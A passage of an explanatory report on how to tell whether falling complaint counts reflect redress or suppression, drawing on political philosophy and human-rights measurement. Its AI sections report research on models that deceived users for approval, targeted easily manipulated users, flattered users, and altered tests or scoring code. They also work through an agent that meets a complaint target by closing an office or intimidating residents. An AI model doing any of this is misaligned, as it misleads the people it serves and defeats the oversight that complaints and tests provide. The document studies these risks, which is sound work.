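The conclusions drawn from these experiments depend on who interprets them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States introduced free labour after slavery. In Jamaica, many freed people left the sugar estates to farm their own plots, and sugar production fell. A planter could call this a failure of free labour, even though the people who left could see it as the point of being free. Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected helps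 to design and interpret such experiments. She also argues that the freed people's resistance to the terms of their work shaped what others understood freedom to mean.

Her account gives observers a reason to ask what came before a fall in conflict. If women in one country march for ten years, win equal pay and then stop, employers have had to listen to them. If the police in another country arrest the organisers in the first month, employers there have learned nothing about what women think. After ten years, the protest count might be the same in both countries.

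Still, contention is neither always necessary nor always enough. Animals and small children have gained some legal protection without protesting, because other people campaigned for them. In the 1870s, white Southerners used organised violence to help overthrow the governments that had protected Black citizens after the American Civil War. Their contention was very effective, but it made things worse. Anderson can correctly answer that these Southerners were not the oppressed, but to say so she needs a way to identify oppression before she looks at who protested.

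### Learning and blockages

Rahel Jaeggi's theory seems well suited to ruling out suppression. According to Fuerstein, her *Progress and Regression* describes progress as a process of "self-enriching experiential learning" and regression as a failure to learn in which people insulate themselves from experience. On this view, a change counts as progress because of how it occurs, whatever state of society it leads to. Jaeggi hopes this will let her criticise injustice anywhere without treating Western societies as the model for everyone else.

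Fuerstein suggests interpreting Jaeggi's idea of a "blockage" to experience as a norm or form of behaviour that systematically denies or undermines the expression of a socially significant frustration. On this reading, censorship and threats against complainants are blockages almost by definition. Jaeggi could condemn the chief of police who frightens complainants without first deciding whether each complaint was justified, because he has prevented the city from finding out.

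Fuerstein's worry about her reliance on substantive values also applies here. In ordinary use, to learn something is to acquire a belief that is true or well supported, so calling a moral change "learning" assumes that the new moral belief is better. People can also expand their view of the world with falsehoods. Even agreement on the facts wouldn't be enough, because two people may both accept that traditional gender roles are a human convention, and one may still prefer to live by them.

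A competent secret police force illustrates the difficulty. Its problem is unrest, and it learns from experience which organisers to arrest, so the next year there is less unrest. Jaeggi would surely reply that this learning enriches nobody and stops everyone else from learning. That seems right, but the reply depends on treating the organisers' experience as equal in importance to the officers'. Fuerstein argues that equality is a substantive value that we cannot derive from the idea of learning alone.

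Fuerstein prefers to state the values openly. On his version of Dewey's theory, everyone's interests count equally, and people's own considered judgements about their lives have priority. He contrasts this with a conservative who sees that a group is deeply unhappy and tells its members to adapt to tradition. In this report's terms, the conservative recommends resignation. Fuerstein rejects this because it overrules what the unhappy people think they need.

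But respect for people's own judgements is less helpful once they have adapted and say they are content. Fuerstein therefore asks what they would say under better conditions. He judges societies with systematic gender hierarchies to be regressive because they don't respond to frustrations that "would forcefully emerge" if women could reflect freely and take part as equals. Observers can make this prediction too confidently about cultures they don't know well. He also accepts that his standard will tend to rank Western countries above others on gender equality, which he calls "weak hegemony". Anyone who criticises complete resignation probably has to accept some drawback of this kind.

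### Coercion and dispersed power

Leibo and colleagues, who want to manage conflict instead of seeking agreement, say a society may be stable because people regard its procedures as legitimate, fear the state, benefit from existing arrangements or are used to them. A society can work even if many people only behave "as-if" they agree with its rules. Someone counting conflicts would find it hard to tell such a society from one where people genuinely agree.

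Their example of coercion is the federal enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent soldiers to get them in. Many white residents obeyed only because they had to. But the students could now attend a school that had illegally excluded them, so coercion can redress a wrong.

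The soldiers stopped people from keeping Black students out of the school, but segregationists still published newspapers, held meetings, brought lawsuits and voted for politicians who agreed with them. The government coerced their conduct without silencing their complaints, whereas the officer who visits a complainant's home wants to stop the complaint itself.

This distinction separates many cases but not all. A government that expels a population commits a grave wrong even if the exiles are free to complain from abroad. To explain why soldiers may escort students into a school but may not drive families from their homes, we need some account of what people are entitled to. Leibo and colleagues recognise some near-universal limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, but regard them as norms that people have built and must defend rather than as timeless truths.

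They look for protection mainly in dispersing power among overlapping authorities, because they think the fundamental danger is that one person, AI system or coalition will gain overwhelming power. They also expect powerful AI systems to be able to manipulate the feedback meant to guide them. In response, they propose designing decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, though this is more a goal than a worked-out design.

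Dispersed power can help people whose own government won't listen. Titina Loizidou could take her claim for property in northern Cyprus to a European court, and a victim of the local police might go to a newspaper or a national regulator. But dispersed power also helped preserve segregation, because southern states had wide control over their schools. Black families needed a federal court that could overrule the state and a president willing to enforce its decision. Leibo and colleagues could fairly answer that this is why they want centres of authority to overlap. Even so, the families depended on the stronger authority being on their side, and overlapping authority doesn't guarantee that.

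### Three people in the imaginary city

The theories' implications are fairly similar for a silenced complainant but differ much more for people who have adapted. The table applies the theories to a man whom officers beat and then threatened, the families from the demolished district, and young residents who think beatings are normal.

| Theory | The threatened man | The expelled families | The resigned young people |
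|---|---|---|---|
| Kitcher | He still has a problem, and his fear keeps him out of the conversation | They had a stake in the old city, so it needs their endorsement | The city should review how it treats them, if the review covers such treatment |
| Anderson | The police lose a critic who could correct their bias | They can correct it only if they can organise from outside | They won't contend, so the police have little reason to change |
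| Jaeggi | The threats block the city from learning | The city avoids learning what the demolition did to them | Something is blocked only if they have failed to learn something |
| Fuerstein's version of Dewey | He is still dissatisfied, so there is no progress | They are still dissatisfied, and their interests count equally | They would probably object if they could reflect freely and as equals |
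| Leibo and colleagues | He needs another authority to appeal to | They need an authority above the city | No conflict arises for an institution to resolve |

The families raise the question of who counts as affected. If only current residents count, the council can improve its score by changing who lives in the city. Kitcher can avoid this because his conversation includes people with a stake in the earlier situation, and Justice Everywhere reports that he also wants someone to represent future generations. If an assembly can represent people who don't exist yet, it can represent people who moved away under duress. The case is harder for Leibo and colleagues, because they want communities to shape their own norms, and the remaining community may be quite happy with what it did.

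Every answer that finds a wrong in the young people's case depends on someone looking beyond what they currently say. Kitcher's answer requires a reviewer, Fuerstein's requires a prediction, and Anderson's requires an ally or an event that changes the young people's expectations. Leibo and colleagues could reply that outsiders who claim to know better are the danger they wanted to avoid. That reply is serious when the question is how people should worship or raise children, but it is weaker for beatings, because they hurt whether or not the victim thinks they are normal.

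### Can a count observe these conditions?

A complaint count can't show whether the conditions in these theories hold. In the earlier model, redress produced the same 1,800 complaints as expulsion, resignation, intimidation or censorship. Redress could pass Kitcher's test while the others fail, but a formula that uses only the complaint total must give all five the same result. Monthly figures wouldn't help either if they also matched.

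An observer can check some of the conditions by finding out whether the city held a review and invited the expelled families, whether complainants suffered reprisals, and whether newspapers could report what happened. Other conditions, such as sympathy, are much harder to check, and Kitcher's indefinite series of conversations never takes place.

Officials can also imitate the conditions that are easiest to observe. The council could hold a public review every year, publish the attendance figures and invite only residents whose jobs depend on the council. If they all praised the police, an observer would know that the city had asked people for their views, but would still have to find out how the council chose those residents and what would have happened to anyone who disagreed.

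## Would an AI system misread suppression as progress, or produce it?

Suppose the mayor of the imaginary city asks an AI adviser whether the police have improved. Recorded complaints have fallen from 3,600 to 1,800, but officers have been threatening people who complain. If the adviser sees the lower count and congratulates her, it has misread suppression as progress. An AI agent could also produce the suppression itself. If the mayor put one in charge of the complaints system and rewarded it for a lower count, it might close the office where people complain.

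These failures need different remedies. The adviser lacks information and would probably give a better answer if somebody told it about the threats. The agent may already have that information, and giving it more could make things worse by showing it which residents are easiest to frighten.

### What the adviser has read

A language model doesn't have to rely only on the count of complaints, because it has learned from much of the public web. But a government that suppresses complaints often controls newspapers too, and developers train models on what those newspapers publish.

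In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in China. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for wording from government-scripted newspaper articles and from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these sources, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would still leave most of this text in the training data.

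The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2 13B, an open model, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country, which the original model had called autocratic.

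Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% on other subjects. The researchers then looked at 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This result is a correlation, and the researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations. They obtained similar results when they repeated three of the studies on newer models.

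These results measure how favourable the answers were, and a more favourable answer isn't always less accurate. Also, nobody asked the models whether a fall in protests was progress. Still, an adviser that tends to repeat a government's account of itself seems more likely to repeat the government's explanation of why complaints fell.

The problem may be growing on the English-language web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles from the web crawls that developers use for training. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise seems to have happened because independent broadcasters in the BBC's category blocked web crawlers while controlled outlets mostly did not. But controlled and independent state media together made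 up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013.

The share is much higher in some smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in these crawls, and more than half of those come from outlets classed as controlled. That class now includes Radio Free Asia, an American government broadcaster that has reported extensively on repression in Xinjiang, so it isn't limited to Chinese propaganda. Even so, someone who asks a model in Uyghur about life in Kashgar may get an answer that depends heavily on what a few governments chose to publish.

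Many AI systems also search the web before they answer. When Li and colleagues supplied models with a country's state media on a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when users asked in their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. The gap arose because the systems cited the commercial outlets less than their traffic would predict, while citing the state-controlled ones about as often as predicted.

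### Language models as judges of other countries

Press freedom is a useful test because a government that restricts the press also restricts reporting about the restrictions. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, had six models rate 180 countries and compared the ratings with the World Press Freedom Index, which relies on expert assessments. The models usually scored countries below the index. ChatGPT did so for 97% of countries and DeepSeek, which came closest to the index, for 71%. The shortfall was largest for the freest countries. On the pooled estimate, a 40-point gap on the index between a free country and an unfree one would shrink to about 30 points in the models' ratings.

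Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the training data is full of criticism that journalists in free countries publish about their own governments, while authoritarian governments keep such criticism out. If so, the models' error resembles that of a friction metric, which rates the reforming police chief below the one who frightened people because the reformer ended the year with more complaints. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and a model that avoids very high scores would also underrate free countries most. The models also rated many countries with little press freedom harshly, so they didn't mistake silence for freedom in general.

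Other tests found errors in both directions. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave two models the questions that country experts answer for V-Dem, a large dataset on democracy. The questions covered 54 features of government in 171 countries, such as whether the media are biased against the opposition. GPT-4o's average rating was less democratic than the experts' in about 80% of countries, while Llama 3.1's was more democratic in 97%. Both models' ratings were very close to the experts' where the experts agreed with one another. The ratings differed most in countries that the experts found hard to judge, which tended to be poorer and less democratic.

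The models are least reliable where suppression is most likely, which is a problem for anyone who wants their help interpreting a quiet dictatorship. The average of the two models was much closer to the experts, but only because the models happened to be biased in opposite directions. Users also can't identify the biased models by where they were built. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models in English and found that those from authoritarian countries gave no more authoritarian responses than the others.

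A model may also rely on a country's reputation and miss recent changes. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models whether deaths in 22 countries would soon rise well above their recent level. For seven countries that get little English-language coverage, including Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama 3.3 predicted a rise in all 210 cases. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model given only eleven facts about recent violence, without the country's name, did better overall.

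When Nemkova added three months of recent event counts to the questions, the forecasts mostly got worse. In the countries that get little coverage, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real escalations and penalises false alarms. So an AI adviser might misuse a friction metric even when the metric is accurate. The adviser's assumptions about a country could keep it from mistaking a dictator's low protest count for progress, but they might also make it miss real redress.

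Some researchers use models to classify individual events, so a model's errors can change the counts. If soldiers shoot unarmed villagers and a model labels the event a battle between armed groups, the record no longer shows an attack on civilians. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested how models classified events in Nigeria and Cameroon. One small general-purpose model, Gemma, made the opposite error and labelled 18% of battles as violence against civilians. A model trained specially on African conflicts applied that label to state forces in Nigeria much less often than to other armed groups. However, its error rates for the two groups did not differ significantly, so most of the gap may come from the records it was tested against.

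Pressure from the user can matter too. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, ran nine model configurations through 90 conversations about armed conflicts. In some, the user pushed for "balance" about atrocities for which international courts had already assigned responsibility. Five of the nine configurations failed in 80–100% of these cases. An official who wants a reassuring report on a crackdown could presumably apply similar pressure.

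Most of these tests used models that are now at least a generation old, and none ran the most relevant test, which is whether a model's verdict on the city's complaint figures changes when the prompt mentions the threats to complainants. A researcher could include the threats in only half of the trials and compare the verdicts. Current models would probably notice an explicit mention of threats, but the case is harder when nobody has been able to report them.

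### Christiano's argument about law enforcement

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, describes how AI systems might produce the suppression themselves. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants fewer reported crimes can try many methods and keep whichever lowers the figure. Preventing crime is harder to pursue this way because the feedback is slower and less reliable. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so he expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

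He applies this to police forces that try to lower complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually, he writes, they would succeed by "hiding information about law enforcement failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens". At first, people would notice some of these failures and improve the measures or ban particular abuses. As the systems became more complicated, making these corrections would become too hard for people and would itself depend on automated trial and error. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

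In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) considers why people might not switch such systems off. The official figures would look excellent, because the systems work to improve them, while critics might have only a vague sense that life was getting worse. People might also have come to depend on the systems and lost the skills to replace them. But Clarke thinks a limited system would do less damage. For example, an AI police service that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day would have no reason to run a long campaign to convince people that complaining was useless, though it might still offer better protection to people who didn't complain.

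Tobias Baumann objected in the comments on Christiano's post that people and organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure. The Chinese officials who intercepted petitioners are an example. Baumann doubted that AI must make this worse, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, given that current machine learning consists largely of trying things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way, but thought that changing this would in some sense require solving alignment.

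Others thought people would use AI to correct the problem. Rohin Shah expected AI systems to improve human reasoning as they became more capable. Carl Shulman argued that the gradual decline Christiano described would be unstable. He reasoned that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control entirely. Christiano himself thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

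*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* uses a historical example to object that people can recognize and ignore absurd answers from a powerful new method. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used it to plan his diet. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more attempts he went back to common sense.

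The analogy is weaker for complaints, because Dantzig would have had to drink the vinegar himself. When a mayor asks for fewer complaints and gets them through suppression, the solution silences the people who could tell her what is wrong with it. The objection works better where someone else, such as a newspaper or a court, can check.

### The cheapest way to halve complaints

Suppose the mayor's agent must cut recorded complaints from 3,600 to 1,800 at the lowest cost. Redress would cost 100 units, because the city would have to retrain or dismiss officers and compensate victims. Intimidating complainants would cost 20. Closing the complaints office would cost only 5. People would still complain at police stations and by letter, but clerks would record half as many of their complaints. An agent that considers only cost and the number of recorded complaints would close the office.

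The mayor might now require the agent to keep the voice rate, v, at its old level. This rules out intimidation, but the agent can still close the office, which lowers the recording rate, r, instead. Redress becomes the cheapest of the three plans only if the mayor protects both rates. Even then, the agent might find other plans. The table adds two, with invented costs, and assumes that each plan produces the same 1,800 complaints.

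| Plan | Cost | What it changes | When the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the complaints office | 5 | Halves r | If only the count matters, or if the mayor protects only v |
| Intimidate complainants | 20 | Halves v | If the mayor protects only r |
| Persuade residents that rough treatment is normal | 40 | Halves f | If she protects v and r |
| Expel the people who suffer half of the abuse | 60 | Halves W inside the city | If she protects f, v and r |
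| Redress | 100 | Halves W | If she also counts wrongs to the people the city expelled |

A weak safeguard can also push the agent towards a worse plan. Suppose the mayor penalizes the agent for each percentage point that v or r falls, instead of forbidding a fall. Closing the office lowers r by 45 points, while intimidation lowers v by 25.

| Penalty per point | Close the office | Intimidate | Redress | Cheapest |
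|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | Close the office |
| 2 | 95 | 70 | 100 | Intimidate |
| 4 | 185 | 120 | 100 | Redress |

With any penalty between 0.75 and 3.2, the agent threatens people instead of just closing an office. The mayor would have been better off with no penalty than with a penalty of 2.

The agent in this example does not prefer suppression. If most complaints came from one faulty radio system that sent officers to the wrong houses, redress might be the easiest plan, and the agent would then choose it.

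The example also leaves out most of what restrains a human police chief, such as conscience, fear of prison and officers who refuse to carry out threats. Today's language models don't purely minimise cost either, because developers train them to refuse many harmful requests. A model openly asked to intimidate complainants would probably refuse. But a plan that makes the complaint form longer, or replaces the office with a website that few victims can use, looks like ordinary administration, so a model is less likely to refuse it.

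### When the system can change what people want

The plan to persuade residents raises a problem that better records can't solve. If a man comes to believe that beatings are normal, he will truthfully tell a surveyor that he is satisfied. If the city rewards an agent for his satisfaction, the agent earns its reward without changing how the police behave.

Micah Carroll and colleagues set out the formal problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the standard model of a learning agent, the reward for an action depends on the action and the situation, and the rule that assigns rewards stays the same. In their model, the rule also depends on what the person currently wants, and the agent's actions can change that. The total reward over time might be:

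R(s₁, a₁, θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, θ₂) + R(s₃, a₃, θ₃) + …

Here, s is the situation, a is the agent's action, and θ is the person's preferences at that moment. An agent that tries to maximise this total can either improve the person's situation or change θ so that the same situation scores higher.

Suppose the man would score life under the present police at 2 out of 10, and life without beatings at 8. If the agent persuades him that beatings are normal, he will score his present life at 9.

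| What the agent does | Score by his original preferences | Score by his later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the beatings | 8 | 8 |
| Persuades him that they are normal | 2 | 9 |

If the agent uses his later preferences, it will persuade him. Using his original preferences gives the right answer here, but the same approach would have failed the women in Andhra Pradesh. An agent that judged everything by their original preferences would have had little reason to tell them they were malnourished.

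Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for the agent, including ones based on a person's initial, final and moment-by-moment preferences. Each objective either risked rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that it ruled out useful help. Kitcher faces a similar difficulty with false consciousness, since someone has to decide which of a person's views deserves authority. The formal model makes this choice explicit, but the designer still has to make it.

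### Models trained to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on its users' approval. They trained small open models in settings that included therapy conversations and help with bookings, with another language model playing the users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. A booking assistant, for example, learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Users who believe this have no reason to complain until they discover the failure.

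The most worrying result was that when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly towards everyone else. A city that tested its agent on a few dozen ordinary residents could easily miss this. Mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad behaviour sometimes helped, but sometimes the models learned a subtler form of manipulation instead.

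A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and that together these had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users quickly noticed and complained in public. Their complaints showed OpenAI how serious the problem was, a safeguard that an agent able to discourage complaints would have removed.

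Competition for approval can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Also in 2025, the testing organisation METR reported that some of that year's most capable models had raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. This is the closest laboratory parallel to closing the complaints office, because the model changes the record without doing the work.

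Simulated societies would be a natural place to study suppression directly. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had one language model set tax rates for a population of simulated workers to raise their total welfare. But the model could only change taxes. It couldn't threaten workers, expel them or edit the welfare figures, so we can infer little about whether it would have. A more relevant experiment would give a model several ways to lower a count of complaints, each with different drawbacks, and record which it chose. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind with a whole simulated society.

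### From the laboratory to a city

No deployed AI system is publicly known to have the objective of reducing protests, complaints or conflict across a society. The closest systems perform only part of that task. Forecasting projects such as the Violence Early-Warning System predict where people will die in armed conflict, but they don't choose policies. Facial recognition helps the Chinese police deter unrest, but officials decide whether to buy it and how to use it.

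The experiments on approval show that training can unintentionally teach a model to improve its ratings by misleading people. They are much weaker evidence about coercion, because the models could only write messages to simulated users. Expelling a district's residents takes police, money and legal authority. A government would have to give an agent those powers, or follow its advice without asking how the plan worked.

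Misleading messages could still do some harm in a city. An agent that answered complainants could tell each of them, politely and fluently, that cases like theirs rarely succeed. If half of them then gave up, the count would fall to 1,800 without any threats, and many residents might be grateful for what they took to be honesty.

A more immediate risk is that an official will use an AI system to meet a target. The mayor who promised to halve complaints could ask a chatbot to "streamline" the complaints process. It might suggest a longer form, a shorter deadline and an identification requirement, each with a respectable justification. Immigrants who feared deportation would be among the first to stop complaining, even though neither the request nor the suggestions mentioned them.

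## Which measurements can tell redress from suppression?

The mayor would learn much more from her complaint figures if she also had a confidential survey. Suppose an outside body asks a random sample of residents whether the police wronged them in the past year, and everyone answers honestly. The survey estimates the number of felt wrongs, W × f in the complaint model, including those nobody complained about. Dividing recorded complaints by felt wrongs gives a reporting ratio, which equals v × r.

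At the start there were 8,000 felt wrongs and 3,600 complaints, or 0.45 complaints per felt wrong. The table adds the survey results for each of the five ways complaints could fall to 1,800.

| What happened | Felt wrongs | Complaints | Ratio | Actual wrongs in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8,000 | 3,600 | 0.45 | 10,000 |
| Intimidation | 8,000 | 1,800 | 0.225 | 10,000 |
| Censorship | 8,000 | 1,800 | 0.225 | 10,000 |
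| Redress | 4,000 | 1,800 | 0.45 | 5,000 |
| Resignation | 4,000 | 1,800 | 0.45 | 10,000 |
| Removal | 4,000 | 1,800 | 0.45 | 5,000 |

The survey detects both intimidation and censorship, because as many people feel wronged as before while the ratio halves. Also asking victims whether they complained would distinguish the two, since interviewers would hear of about 4,000 complaints under censorship but only 2,000 under intimidation.

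The ratio can also show that a reformer succeeded even though complaints rose. Complaints rose to 4,032 under the chief who disciplined violent officers, but a survey would have found that felt wrongs fell from 8,000 to 5,600. The ratio would have risen from 0.45 to 0.72, which suggests that residents had become more willing to complain.

Resignation looks the same as redress in the survey, because people who regard rough treatment as normal don't tell an interviewer that anyone wronged them. Only a measure of the wrong itself can distinguish the two. For example, doctors could record the injuries of everyone who leaves custody, or auditors could compare the wages an employer owes with the wages it pays. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a wrong, which risks paternalism.

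Removal passes even that test, because the expelled families no longer appear in the city's custody records or its survey. To detect it, researchers have to follow the people who lived in the city at the start, wherever they are now.

### What a survey can miss

Real surveys are less precise than this one. Suppose the city has 400,000 adults and each felt wrong has a different victim. A survey of 2,000 people would find about 40 victims after intimidation and 20 after redress, but chance could easily put the first count between 28 and 52 and the second between 11 and 29. Such a survey would usually detect a halving of felt wrongs, but it could miss a fall of a fifth.

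Fear is a bigger problem. If the threats that halve the voice rate also make people half as likely to tell an interviewer what happened, the survey will record 4,000 felt wrongs instead of 8,000. The ratio then returns to 0.45, and intimidation looks the same as redress. As far as Gonçalves and colleagues could tell, the American crime survey avoided this under Secure Communities, since Hispanic residents kept answering it. People in a police state have less reason to trust an interviewer to keep their answers secret. List experiments can't solve this problem, because a margin of error of nine points is too large to measure something that happens to 2% of people.

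Asking about specific acts can help detect harm that people have resigned themselves to. A young man who thinks beatings are normal may truthfully answer yes to "Did an officer hit you?" and no to "Did the police wrong you?" The American task force on workplace harassment found a similar gap when interviewers described specific behaviour.

### The price of speaking

Analysts can also check what happens to people who complain. If complaints fall while arrests and dismissals of complainants rise, suppression is the more likely explanation. But the number of punishments can mislead in the same way as the number of complaints. Suppose the police arrest 100 of 1,000 protesters one year, and five of the ten who dare to march the next. Arrests have fallen by 95%, while each protester's risk of arrest has risen from 10% to 50%. An analyst should estimate how likely someone who speaks is to be punished,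 and how severe that punishment would be.

That chance can't be calculated where nobody speaks, so researchers have to use other signs, such as recent sentences and bans on organisations. Russia had 1,217 political prisoners at the end of 2025, according to the Russian rights group Memorial, as reported by Radio Liberty's Russian service. During the year the authorities also labelled 215 people and organisations "foreign agents" and banned 78 organisations as "undesirable", both more than in 2024. But a government can lower its count of political prisoners by charging critics with fraud, or by having them fired instead of arrested.

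### Complaints upheld and remedied

The share of complaints that lead to a remedy measures redress more directly. But intimidation can raise this share, because people with strong evidence may be the last to give up. Suppose the city upheld 360 of 3,600 complaints before the threats began and 270 of 1,800 afterwards. The share upheld would have risen from 10% to 15%, even though 90 fewer victims won their cases.

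Dividing remedies by felt wrongs avoids this mistake. The city remedied 4.5% of felt wrongs before the threats and 3.4% afterwards. Analysts would also need to check a sample of remedies with the victims, because a signed form proves as little here as in China's petition system.

### When speaking becomes safe

The most revealing check may be to remove the penalty for complaining and see whether complaints rise. If they jump and many concern incidents from earlier years, people were holding them back. The city could test this by accepting anonymous complaints at a randomly chosen half of its police stations. If complaints rose from 100 to 180 a month at those stations and stayed level at the others, fear of being identified had probably kept many people quiet.

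A count that stays low is harder to interpret. Residents may have little to complain about, may be resigned, or may suspect a trap, possibly with good reason. In 1957 Mao Zedong encouraged people to criticise the Chinese Communist Party, and the party then punished hundreds of thousands of them as "rightists". Anyone who remembers such a campaign will take a long time to believe that speech is safe.

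The checks have different weaknesses, so a suspicious fall is easier to explain when several of them are available.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | How officials can manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey of victims | Intimidation and censorship | Resignation, and people who have left or are in prison | Frighten respondents or choose the pollster |
| Price of speaking | Reprisals against critics | Fear so complete that nobody speaks | Use fines, dismissals, exile or non-political charges |
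| Complaints upheld and remedied | Complaints procedures that lead nowhere | Victims who never complain | Drive weaker cases away or extract signatures |
| Lifting the penalties | Grievances that people held back | Resignation and distrust | Lift them briefly, or only where little is wrong |
| Direct measure of the wrong | Resignation, and abuse nobody reports | Abuse moved out of sight or out of the area | Falsify records or switch to methods that leave no marks |

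### Are human rights getting worse, or are monitors looking harder?

All of these checks also depend on the measurers keeping to the same standard, and researchers disagree about whether human rights monitors have done so. Amnesty International and the US State Department publish annual reports on abuses around the world, which academics convert into scores such as the five-point Political Terror Scale. On these scores, governments' average treatment of their people barely changed between the late 1970s and 2010, although electoral democracy spread during that time.

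Clark and Sikkink (2013) argue in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* that better information may be hiding improvement. They compared human rights scores for Latin American countries with evidence from truth commissions, which are official inquiries into past abuses, and advised extra caution about using such scores to judge change. Their concern corresponds to a rising recording rate in the complaint model.

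Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, also argues that monitors have become stricter, because they look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. Academics coded torture as "frequent" in both years, but they based the later judgement on a far more detailed report. Monitors also came to cover more kinds of abuse. Amnesty did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been making opponents disappear for years.

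Fariss tried to correct for this with a statistical model. In simplified form, the chance that a country receives the worst score is:

P(worst score) = F(α − βθ)

Here θ is the government's true respect for people's physical safety, α is the strictness of the standard, β reflects how closely the score tracks θ, and F converts any number into a probability. If β is 1 and both α and θ are 0, the chance of the worst score is 50%. If respect improves to 1 and the standard doesn't change, the chance falls to about 27%. But if α also rises to 1, the chance is still 50%, so the score doesn't show the improvement.

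The scores alone can't separate a rise in θ from a rise in α, so the model also needs data with a fixed standard. Fariss used five datasets on mass killings and political executions. Their compilers revise old entries when new evidence appears. He held α constant for these datasets and let it change for the eight indicators from annual reports. The results showed respect for physical safety improving over time.

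Cingranelli and Filippov, in *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, object that mass killings produce almost the whole trend. They replaced the real data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still obtained a similar improvement. When they gave all the indicators similar influence on the result, they found no improvement. This is a serious objection for measuring suppression, because a government could stop massacring its opponents and hold them as political prisoners instead.

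Fariss replied that his critics had concentrated on how academics code the reports, when his claim was that the standard changes in how monitors write them. Later research supports him on this point. Political scientists trained software to predict scores from the wording of reports, and software trained on reports from 1977–86 predicted scores that were too lenient for countries in 2012–16. They also removed the dates from State Department reports on 2005 and gave them to coders in 2016, mixed with current ones. They found no evidence that the coders judged the old reports differently from the people who had first scored them, so any change in standards was probably in how the reports were written.

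The software results also suggest that an analyst should trust a 30-year trend in killings more than one in torture. The way reports translated into scores changed considerably for torture and political imprisonment but little, if at all, for killings and disappearances. This doesn't show that Fariss's upward trend is right, since the researchers didn't measure actual abuse.

Monitors can also become less demanding. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) reports that the Trump administration closed most offices of the State Department's human rights bureau, and that the department published "streamlined" reports in August 2025. According to Michigan Public (2025), these were about a third as long as the previous year's. Freedom House (2025), an American organisation that rates political freedom, says they left out sections on subjects such as peaceful assembly,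 prison conditions and fair trials.

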